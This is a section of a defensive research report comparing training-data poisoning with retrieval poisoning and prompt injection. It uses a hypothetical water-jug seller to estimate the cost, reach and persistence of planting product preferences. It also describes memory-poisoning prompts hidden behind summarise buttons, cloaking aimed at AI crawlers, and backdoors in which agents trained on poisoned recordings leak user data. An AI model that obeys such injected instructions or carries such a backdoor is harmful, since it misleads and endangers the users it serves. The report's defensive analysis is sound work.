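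Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past them all. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, particularly if Google trains several of them on variants of the same known attacks, so an unfamiliar attack might get past more than one. The fixed rules are the least likely to miss an unfamiliar attack, because they restrict actions regardless of how an instruction is worded.

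### Tested and proposed defences compared

| Defence | Route | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Training | In use; tested on old image links | Rejects harmless changes; needs a trusted original |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Training | Estimated from Wikipedia's edit history | Misses subtle edits and little-watched articles |
| Comment-aware extraction, provenance filtering, comparison of crawls | Training | Proposed only | No effect on attackers who own their site |
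| Quality and anomaly filters | Training | Tested on published poison | Fluent poison passes |
| Backdoor searches | Training | Tested on models poisoned after pretraining | Miss unfamiliar triggers; cannot find false beliefs |
| Further clean training | Training | Tested on models poisoned in pretraining | Leaves some backdoors in place |
| Pruning | Training | Tested on fine-tuned backdoors | Damages general ability |
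| Site blocking | Retrieval | One small test | Claims return through other sites |
| Injection classifiers | Retrieval | Tested, including by adaptive attackers | Adapted attacks often succeed |
| Agreement among sources | Retrieval | Guarantee for some questions; benchmark tests | Data voids and copied claims |
| Ranking instructions by source | Retrieval | Tested | Does not stop false claims |
| Separating untrusted text from actions | Retrieval | Guarantee for actions; benchmark tests | Some tasks fail; false claims remain |
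| Google's layers | Retrieval | In use; no rates published | Unknown contribution of each layer |
| Checking a backdoored agent's actions | Training | Proposed only | Cannot stop harmful text in answers |

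## Cost, detectability and persistence on a common scale

A common view is that poisoning training data costs more than poisoning live retrieval but lasts longer. To test this, suppose the Larkwell's seller wants AI models to favour the Larkwell over a rival jug. The seller can try to plant that preference in training data or publish a page for search tools to find.

### What a planted preference would cost

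The training estimate combines the preference experiments of Graf and colleagues with their HalfLife inclusion rates. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, read about 52 billion tokens. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of those were poison. To plant that much through comment sections, the seller would need:

52,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 520,000 poisoned tokens

520,000 ÷ 50 tokens per comment = 10,400 comments in the corpus

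10,400 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 8 million pages tried

Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the seller would post about 263,000 comments. This assumes that the developer filters pages as Dolma 3's makers do, that moderators delete nothing, and that a comment affects a model as much as the same number of tokens did in the experiment. The last assumption is generous, because the experimental poison imitated chat transcripts, and without the speaker labels it had no lasting effect on the largest model.

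The attacker gains little. After pretraining, the poisoned model chose the attacker's preferred option 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning cut the difference to 2.3 points, or about one extra comparison in every 43.

A seller who owns websites may need far fewer texts. At 1,000 tokens a page, 520 pages would hold the same amount of poison. Poison Fountain's prose survived filtering 13% of the time in FineWeb's pipeline and 0.1% of the time in DCLM-baseline's. At those rates, the seller would need Common Crawl to store about 4,000 pages to poison FineWeb, or 520,000 to poison DCLM-baseline. The Pravda network had roughly 40,000 English pages in the archive by late 2025, so 4,000 is realistic for an organised publisher. Poisoning training data is therefore not always expensive, though the cost depends heavily on filters that the seller can't see.

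### Whether the amount or the share matters

Nobody knows whether a planted preference depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the corpus. If the amount matters, 263,000 comments would be enough for a corpus of any size. If the share matters, the seller would have to post about 30 million comments to reach the same share of Dolma 3's final mix, and 76 million for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's. To post 76 million, the seller would have to comment on most of the 70 to 100 million pages with open forms in a Common Crawl snapshot.

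Grouping Graf's results by the amount of poison, which the paper does not do, gives some hints. The table pairs models that were exposed to similar amounts of poison but whose data contained it in proportions that differ tenfold.

| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Rise after pretraining | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
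| 709 million | 284,000 | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 0.01% | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

After pretraining, the first pair looks like evidence that the amount of poison predicts the results, since a tenfold lower share made no obvious difference. The second pair fits this less well, because the larger model had only 13% less poison but a 30% smaller rise. The share alone doesn't predict the results either, since at a share of 0.001% the rise grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

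These comparisons can't settle the question because model size changed along with everything else. Experiments on other content also disagree. Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the amount of poisoned data rather than its share of the corpus, while Wei and colleagues' inserted biographies were harder to memorise in a larger corpus. The estimate for a corpus the size of Llama 3's is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly 300, before allowing for moderation or fine-tuning.

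### How many answers one page can change

On the retrieval route, the seller might need only one page. If the page is already in the search index, the expected number of changed answers is:

answers changed = questions asked × P(search) × P(retrieved) × P(adopted)

P(search) is the chance that the assistant searches the web. As before, the last two factors are the chances of retrieval and adoption. The table compares a question that names the Larkwell with a general question about the best jug for removing lead. All the values are invented.

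| | Question naming the Larkwell | General question about jugs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 500 | 200,000 |
| P(search) | 90% | 90% |
| P(retrieved) | 80% | 0.2% |
| P(adopted) | 50% | 10% |
| Answers changed a month | 180 | 36 |

Although 400 times as many people ask the general question, the page changes five times as many answers to the narrow one, where it has almost no competition.

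To put training on the same scale, we assume that a planted preference affects only the 10% of answers given without a search, and changes 2.3% of them. It would change about one answer a month to the narrow question and 460 a month to the general one. Over a year, about 5,500 answers to the general question would change, one for every 48 comments posted. The single page would change 432 answers to the general question over the same year.

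With these values, poisoning training data changes more answers to the popular question in total, but poisoning retrieved pages costs far less per changed answer. The training figure is probably too high, because Graf's test offered only two familiar names, while a model answering the general question could recommend dozens of jugs.

Poisoning retrieval becomes harder once others have written about the subject. After Thomas Germain's hot dog hoax, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first, but it failed. Germain told Scientific American that his own claim probably had the advantage because a BBC article and several blog posts had already repeated it.

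Many pages compete on commercial subjects, but companies' own pages still get into the answers. In a study Germain cited, about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best of something drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. That rate covers all such companies together, so any one seller's chance would be much lower. ChatGPT may also have cited a company's post without recommending the company.

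### Delay, reach and visibility

| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months after data collection ends | Hours to days |
| Who can receive a changed answer | Anyone who asks a model about the subject | People whose questions retrieve the page |
| What the user sees | An answer with no source for the claim | Usually a link |
| Who can trace the cause | The developer, or anyone if the corpus is public | Users, rivals, researchers and the search company |
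| What ends the effect | Further training or a new model | Removal, lower ranking or competing pages |

Published cutoff and release dates show how long poisoned training data takes to reach users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of model specifications, that model's training data ends in January 2026, and Anthropic released it on 9 June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed that release to add safety testing.

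The gap between training cutoff and release was about two months for Claude Haiku 4.5 and six for Claude Opus 3, based on the cutoffs in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and assuming the date in each model's technical name is close to its release. An attacker would have to wait at least that long, because the text must also be published early enough for a crawler to collect it. Germain's page needed less than a day, so retrieval is the only practical route for a seller with a product launch next week.

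All users of a model share its weights, but a planted preference about water filters can reach only those who ask about them. A page can also reach beyond one company's users, because several search tools may index it.

The more often the attack succeeds, the easier it is for an auditor to notice. In the invented example, the page changes 36% of answers to the question naming the Larkwell. An auditor who asked that question ten times would have about a 99% chance of seeing the claim at least once, if the answers were independent. On the general question, the page changes about one answer in 5,600, so the auditor would probably miss the claim.

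The trained preference is also hard to detect. An auditor would need to ask each of two models about 7,400 independent questions to distinguish a rate of 53.6% from one of 51.3%, with an 80% chance of finding the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. One of the models would have to be a clean version of the other, which nobody outside the company is likely to have.

Links in AI answers make poisoned content in live retrieval easier to trace, but only if readers follow them. Germain said that readers seldom do, and that some linked pages don't contain the information attributed to them. When someone plants comments to poison training data, each site owner sees one or two odd posts, while a company that filters spam for many websites has a better chance of noticing 263,000 of them.

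### How long the effect lasts

A planted preference can last as long as the model stays in use. Going by the withdrawal dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the dates in the models' technical names, Claude models from 2024 and 2025 lasted between 12 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1) and 25 months (Claude 3 Haiku). The delay before release adds to the time between collecting text and withdrawing the model, so text collected for Claude Opus 3 in August 2023 could have affected answers until January 2026.

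Retirement may not be final, because Anthropic preserves the weights and hopes to make old models available again. Cloud companies that sell access to Claude set some retirement dates themselves, and nobody can enforce a retirement date for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Poisoned text can also outlast a model trained on it, because developers reuse old corpora. Wei and colleagues built their 2025 models on DCLM-baseline, a corpus from 2024, and Dolma 3 includes an even older copy of Wikipedia. A claim planted once could therefore enter several developers' models over several years without further work by the attacker.

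But "lasting" describes the text and the weights better than the preference, because fine-tuning removed most of the preference before anybody could have used the model. The word also describes backdoors better than the preference.

Poisoned web content usually stops affecting live retrieval sooner than it stops affecting models trained on it. Khodayari and colleagues rechecked instructions planted in the bodies of web pages and found that about a third had gone after three months. Deleting a page may not end its effect immediately, because a search tool can answer from a stored copy until its crawler returns. OpenAI's figure of 24 hours for its systems to adjust to robots.txt changes suggests that such delays can be short, though it doesn't measure how long a deleted page stays in the index.

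A page in a data void can keep influencing AI answers for as long as it stays online. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with hula hoops, a subject on which few people have a reason to write a competing page. When the presenter searched for the ranking during the Scientific American interview, Google's AI Overview repeated the invented names, even though Germain had already exposed his hot dog hoax.

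### When an assistant remembers the poison

Many assistants now store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones, so a single exposure to poisoned content can have a lasting effect without changing the model's weights.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to influence AI assistants' memory for promotional purposes. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

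The companies had put the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The Larkwell's seller could use this method for the same goal as the other two.

In these cases the instruction arrived in the user's own message, so they used neither the training route nor the retrieval route. Delivery through the user's message weakens any defence that trusts users more than web pages. Microsoft lists instructions hidden in web pages, documents and emails as another way to alter memory, and that method would use retrieval.

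The report counts attempts, not altered memories. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. It gives no success rate. The expected effect can still be put on the same scale as the others. If 1,000 people click the seller's button, 20% of their assistants store the instruction, each of those people asks two relevant questions before deleting it, and the model follows it half the time, the seller changes 200 answers. (These values are invented too.)

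Researchers who audit a chatbot in the usual way, from a new account, will also miss bias stored in memory, because it exists only in the affected users' accounts. Those users may have forgotten the click that caused it by the time they ask for a recommendation.

A false claim retrieved from a web page could also enter a model's weights if a user shared the conversation containing it and a developer later trained on that conversation. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. This path from retrieval to training is hypothetical, and Anthropic filters its data.

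Small amounts of poison can matter during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the success of a backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack used triggers and harmful answers placed in the data deliberately, which is very different from a claim that happens to appear in a conversation.

### The cost of cleaning up

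Removing known text from a corpus takes little effort if the developer does it before training. Wei and colleagues wanted to clear their corpus of earlier copies of the passages they planned to insert, so they searched for matching documents and removed 7,540, less than 0.002% of the total. A manual check found few mistakes. A developer could remove a known comment campaign in much the same way.

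A search for matching text depends on knowing the wording, so it can miss rewritten versions of a claim, and a model can still learn the claim from them. In another of Wei's experiments, when each biography appeared many times, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from a name alone than one trained on exact copies.

Fully repairing a model after training may mean retraining it from scratch, which a developer is unlikely to do for a bias as small as a 2.3-point preference for a water jug. Graf's 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four servers. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 90,000 times as much, or more than four months on 1,000 of the same servers.

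Waiting is much cheaper. Developers replace their models regularly, so they can delete the text from the next corpus and keep using the old model until the new one is ready. The old model stays poisoned in the meantime, which might be acceptable if it gives biased answers about jugs, but not if it has a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program.

Removing retrieval poison takes little work per page, but many companies have to do it. The website's host can delete the page, and each search company can remove it from its own index, but copies on other sites remain. Publishing a correction can also reinforce a false claim, if Germain is right that the BBC article debunking his claim helped that claim beat a rival one. The correction gives a model better evidence, but it also adds another page connecting his name with hot dogs.

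Assistant memory has to be cleaned one user at a time. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also provides searches that companies' security teams can use to find suspicious links in emails, chat messages and click records. A match shows that somebody received or clicked a link, so the team still has to check whether the assistant stored anything. The searches cover a week by default and 30 days at most, but a stored instruction can remain until the user deletes it. A team that starts looking two months after the click may find no trace of the link even though the assistant is still following the instruction.

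## Whether data curation and retrieval filtering should be designed together

Most of the defences tested so far protect only training data or only live retrieval. A company that trains models and also lets them browse could plan data curation and retrieval filtering together, to one of three degrees.

In the loosest arrangement, the team that builds the corpus and the team that runs the browsing product keep separate filters but share what they find, such as suspicious addresses and passages of planted text. If the browsing team finds instructions to AI systems on the Larkwell page, it sends the page's address and wording to the corpus team.

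With shared components, both teams also use some of the same software. They might share the program that extracts text from pages, a classifier that scores pages for injected instructions, or provenance labels, which record where a passage came from and whether the site's owner or a commenter wrote it. Each team still decides what to do with a score or a label.

The most tightly joined design is a single policy with one threshold, so that a page that fails the check stays out of both the training corpus and the model's context. Google already handles permissions this way, since its Google-Extended setting covers both training and some live retrieval. But a site's owner sets permission as a yes or no, whereas a filter can only estimate whether a page is poisoned.

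### Searching stored corpora after an alert

The simplest argument for sharing is that training and live retrieval use many of the same pages, and planted instructions are repetitive. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl averaged 42 per host, and many had the same wording. When a browsing product detects an injection, the corpus team can search its archive for that wording and may well find dozens more.

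Such a search takes little computation. Khodayari and colleagues considered machine-learning detectors for their scan but found them too computationally demanding for more than a billion pages. They instead used an algorithm that looks for thousands of phrases at once, in time proportional to the amount of text. Adding a phrase from a live alert would require almost no extra computation. Searching by wording is also safer than searching by address, because the archived copy of a page may date from before the attacker changed it.

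A corpus scan could also give the browsing team a list of sites to block. The list from Khodayari's scan would be short, at 285 hosts. But some of the injections were in listings that outsiders had posted on large platforms, so blocking those hosts would also remove many honest listings.

DFRLab's study of the Pravda network is an example of shared intelligence. Investigators had already built a public dashboard of the network's articles, and DFRLab used it to search for those articles in Common Crawl. DFRLab recommends that developers audit such archives before training. A warning is much more useful before a training run than after it, because blocking a site doesn't change a model already trained on its pages.

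### Comparing the pages that crawlers and agents receive

A website can recognise an AI company's bots and show them something different from what people see, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes cloaking aimed at AI agents as a form of attack. A company that runs both a training crawler and a fetcher for users could look for cloaking by requesting the same page with both and comparing the copies.

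Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites treat AI visitors differently. In October 2026 they requested 19,678 pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 names. In each comparison they changed only the name, not the connection or software. Because pages also change between visits, they fetched each one three times as an ordinary Chrome browser and counted only differences larger than this normal variation. They detected 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages with this method.

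| Name the visitor gave | Purpose | Sites refusing it | Sites altering the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Archive used in training | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | User's request | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | User's request | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Invented research bot | Comparison | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Chrome, fetched again | Comparison | 0.2% | 0.9% |

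Refusals were far more common than altered pages. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI visitor, 350 refused only training crawlers and 16 refused only fetchers acting for users. Comparing the two copies would therefore mostly identify publishers that object to AI training. Most of the altered text didn't indicate an attack either, because the invented bot received altered text almost as often, even though it named no AI company.

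Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems in the pages they served to AI visitors but not in those they served to browsers. In the clearest case, a major news publisher gave AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored text, which was missing from the copies for browsers and for Google's search crawler. The publisher served this page whichever AI name the request used, so comparing a training crawler's copy with a user fetcher's would not have revealed the sponsored text without an ordinary browser's copy as well. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search products also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy for AI.

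The researchers could imitate an AI company's name but not its network addresses. When Anthropic's real fetcher requested 180 pages that had refused the imitation, it received 77% of them, so many sites evidently check more than the name. A malicious site could do the same and show its special page only to genuine AI visitors. Search engines have faced this problem for years. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility*, bought ten cloaking programs on underground markets, and three of them relied on a $350-a-year list of 54,166 addresses used by search engines and other crawlers. An AI company can make the comparison better than outsiders can, because it can send requests from its real addresses.

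Cloaking may also be more common where it is profitable. Invernizzi and colleagues searched for terms that attract fraud, such as luxury products and weight-loss supplements, and found that 11.7% of the top 100 search results cloaked against Google's crawler. Chen and colleagues' main findings cover popular sites of every kind, so they don't rule out higher rates among pages that sell water filters.

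Comparing every page would be impractical. Invernizzi and colleagues' cloaking detector had a false-positive rate of 0.9%, which would produce about 18 million false alarms in a snapshot of two billion pages. Chen's full method needs 18 requests per page. Spot checks on pages already flagged are more realistic.

In a sample of less popular sites, about 20% to 22% refused the training crawlers, but only 8% to 11% refused the user fetchers. Some legitimate pages that an assistant can read while browsing are therefore missing from training data, whereas the Larkwell's seller allows every crawler. A subject with good coverage on the live web could still be a data void in the corpus. This matters for joint design because a filter that checks claims against other pages might give different results for training data and live retrieval.

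### Attacks split between training and browsing

In the injected-trigger attack of Hu and colleagues, neither the training-data filter nor the retrieval filter can examine the whole attack, because the command is in the training documents and the page the agent later reads contains only the trigger. The harmful program is on the attacker's server, where the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the model or the page.

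Sharing findings could help the browsing and corpus teams detect poisoning. If the browsing team noticed an odd string on a page, the corpus team could check whether it also appeared beside the same command in hundreds of training documents. No one has published a test of this approach, and it would catch only the weaker form of the attack. The natural trigger, an ordinary file path, worked far more often, and the browsing team would see nothing unusual to report. Hu and colleagues point out that a defender can't delete such paths from an agent's input without making the agent less useful.

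### Where retrieved text already becomes training data

Data curation and retrieval filtering are harder to design separately when text fetched during use later becomes training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a guide to data controls in the company's browser, says that OpenAI may train on pages a user browses if the user turns on a setting that is off by default. Training on chats, if the user allows it, can also include page content attached through the browser's sidebar. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, a site's block on GPTBot also covers content acquired through Atlas.

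Anthropic may use consumers' chats and coding sessions to train its models if users allow it, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* includes data from Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, but excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the conversation.

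These documents show what the companies may do, but not how much browsed text ends up in a training run. They matter for filtering because a crawler would probably miss a page that no other page links to, but the page could still enter the training data this way when a user opens it.

Reinforcement learning with live search is another path. The agent searches the web, reads pages and answers questions, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trained research agents this way, and *OpenWebRL* (2026) trained agents to operate real websites. Developers have a reason to accept the exposure, since *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared 7-billion-parameter agents and found that those trained on the live web consistently did better than those trained on fixed or simulated web data.

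*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) reports that live search also makes training slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, so some developers use simulated search or combine it with live search. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), the agent trained on a frozen collection of web pages and used live search only afterwards. A developer can filter a frozen collection before training starts, but live search requires a filter that checks each page as it arrives, so the same check serves both browsing and training.

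The best evidence of harm concerns recordings made by browsing agents. A developer can record a capable "teacher" agent as it explores websites, then fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the pages that a teacher visited on a benchmark of simulated websites. When the teacher obeyed, its recording showed an agent leaking the user's information. Language models then ran two further checks, labelling and ranking the recordings, but 1,242 poisoned samples still passed and made up 2.3% of the training set.

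The student obeyed the planted instruction in 41% of tasks before fine-tuning and 92% afterwards. On a second benchmark, in which agents used tools instead of websites, the rate rose from 17% to 100%. The students also became much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only performance would have seen an improvement.

The teacher produces a poisoned recording only if it follows instructions injected into the page, so making it more resistant to injection while browsing also protects the training data. The web teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably follow such instructions much less often. Later training may not remove the backdoor, however. When Boisvert and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a tool-using agent with a similar backdoor, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3% while attack success stayed above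 99%. The reward depended only on finishing clean tasks, so the training did not penalise the backdoor.

### Reasons to keep the filters apart

Filtering mistakes have different consequences in training data curation and live retrieval. A false alarm matters less to someone building a corpus than to a user waiting for the page. A missed injection does little harm in pretraining, but during retrieval it could lead an agent to send money or reveal private information.

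The time available differs as well. A corpus builder can take weeks, but has so many pages that only a check that uses little compute can run on all of them. A browsing product must respond in seconds, but handles only a few pages per task, so a large model can examine each one. A single classifier might need too much compute for the corpus or be too weak for the agent. The input also differs, because Common Crawl doesn't run a page's scripts, but browsers do, and so do some other crawlers, as Graf and colleagues note. A shared extraction program would have to handle pages with and without their scripts run.

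An attacker with an account can also learn from a live filter by showing a browsing product successive versions of a page and seeing which ones it accepts. A private corpus filter gives no such feedback, at least until the developer releases a model months later. If both routes use the same classifier, an attacker can practise on the browsing product and then publish the successful version for training crawlers to collect. Using different classifiers makes this method less reliable. In the laboratory tests of retrieval, strings tuned to one embedding model usually failed against another.

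This objection is weaker for open corpora, because attackers can already download their filters and run them privately. Developers also have an advantage when filtering training data, because they can rescan the archive with a newer classifier just before training, while a browsing filter must classify each page when it arrives.

A detector used for both data curation and retrieval filtering can miss the same attack at both stages. Boisvert and colleagues used Granite Guardian, a model that checks text for harmful content, before training and again on the finished web agent. It flagged none of the poisoned web recordings before training. The attack then succeeded in 93% of tasks when Granite Guardian monitored the agent, compared with 92% when it did not.

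Other detectors did better on one kind of poison but badly on another. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings that contained planted instructions, with no false alarms. In a separate experiment, where the poisoned samples contained a trigger but no instruction, it caught only 3.2%. Even a 69.3% detection rate would have left about 380 poisoned samples in the web data, more than the 225 that were enough for the backdoor to work at least occasionally in the separate experiment.

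This is the closest published work to a test of joint design, but it was built to compare attacks rather than ways of organising a defence. There seems to be no controlled test of joint design. Such a test would give the same poisoned pages to a training pipeline and a browsing agent, protect them first with separate filters and then with shared ones, and let attackers adapt to each arrangement. It would have to count both the attacks stopped and the clean pages filtered out in training and retrieval.

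Data curation and retrieval filtering are harder to design together in practice when different organisations control them. Common Crawl collects pages, other organisations filter them into corpora, and others train models or sell browsing products. According to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, Anthropic receives content from web search providers when it develops or delivers features such as web search. It can filter the results it receives, but it doesn't control a provider's index. Google runs its own crawlers, search index and models, so it could coordinate the two much more easily.

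Privacy limits what teams can share even within one company, because an alert from a browsing product reveals a page that somebody opened. OpenAI says it deletes page contents immediately after Atlas summarises them for its memory feature. That protects users, but if the corpus team later discovers a poisoned page, the company may be unable to tell whose browser memories the page affected.

A single policy could help attackers suppress legitimate content. Suppose a consumer magazine publishes a critical test of the Larkwell. The seller could post an instruction to AI systems in the comments, hoping that the filter would drop the whole article. If it did, a single policy would remove the magazine's findings from both the corpus and live answers. A shared extraction program that labelled comments separately would let both teams discard the comment and keep the article. Graf and colleagues have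 proposed such extraction, but it remains untested.

### One classifier at two thresholds

The data curation and retrieval teams can use the same classifier scores but make different decisions about which pages to filter. Suppose a classifier scores every page for injected instructions, and each team chooses the score above which it acts. The team with the lower threshold will flag more pages. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are invented, but the share of injected pages comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who found 9,676 in 1.2 billion, or about eight per million.

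| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Injected pages flagged | 95% | 60% |
| Clean pages wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.01% |
| Corpus of 1.2 billion pages: injected pages kept | 480 | 3,900 |
| Corpus of 1.2 billion pages: clean pages lost | 24 million | 120,000 |
| One million pages opened by users: injected pages missed | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| One million pages opened by users: false alarms | 20,000 | 100 |

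The corpus builder might choose the low threshold and accept losing 2% of the clean pages. The browsing team would probably choose the high threshold, because the low one would interrupt one page view in 50 with a false alarm.

For every million pages, moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 2.8 more injected pages and adds 19,900 false alarms:

19,900 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 7,100 false alarms per extra injection caught

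The low threshold is therefore worth using only where missing an injection is at least 7,100 times as bad as a false alarm. That is unlikely for a chatbot summarising an article but may be true for an agent about to make a payment. If 1% of page views came just before a payment, using the low threshold for those and the high one for the rest would produce about 300 false alarms per million page views instead of 20,000.

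The trade-off also depends on how common injections are. If one page in 1,000 on a group of sites contained an injection, the low threshold would add only about 57 false alarms for each extra injection caught. The same score can therefore justify different actions on different sites, even within one browsing product, and a single threshold for both training data and retrieval would not account for these differences.

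### Whether models need to read about injection

The 24 million clean pages lost at the low threshold would be the ones that most resemble injections, including security articles that quote them. Most of the phrase matches in Khodayari's scan of ordinary page text were not real injections, so a corpus builder who deleted every match would remove more discussion of attacks than actual attacks.

This might leave a model worse at recognising injections when it browses. No published experiment seems to have tested that directly, but research on toxic language suggests the concern is reasonable. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on corpora filtered in different ways. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it. The alignment pretraining experiments described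 earlier gave a similar hint, since adding documents about badly behaved AI made the post-trained model less likely to choose harmful options.

Neither result settles the question for injection. Toxicity is a property of the language itself, whereas a sentence becomes an injection because of where it appears and whom it addresses. Developers can also teach resistance in post-training with examples they choose and label, as OpenAI did when it trained a model to rank instructions by their source. A corpus builder could remove live injections, keep articles about them and rely on post-training to teach resistance, but this requires a classifier that can tell the injections from the articles.

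### How official guidance divides the risks

Official documents mostly treat the two routes as separate risks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies poisoning of a generative model's training data as a supply-chain attack and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate category. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in several countries, covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but its discussion of web data concentrates on datasets, including attacks through the expired domains and timed edits that Carlini and colleagues studied. It recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. Such provenance records could help defend against poisoning by either route.

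OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, groups these attacks differently. Its 2025 list for language-model applications separates prompt injection from data and model poisoning. But the poisoning entry covers retrieval data as well as training data, so a false passage in a company's document store falls under the same entry as a poisoned training corpus. OWASP's 2026 list for agents has separate entries for hijacked goals, poisoned memory and context, and compromised supply chains.

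The Larkwell page could fall under several of these entries. Its instruction is a prompt injection when an agent reads it, a poisoned memory if the agent stores it, and poisoned training data if a developer fine-tunes a model on a recording of an agent that obeyed it. If a company assigns each entry to a different team, three teams could be working on the same page without knowing what the others have found.
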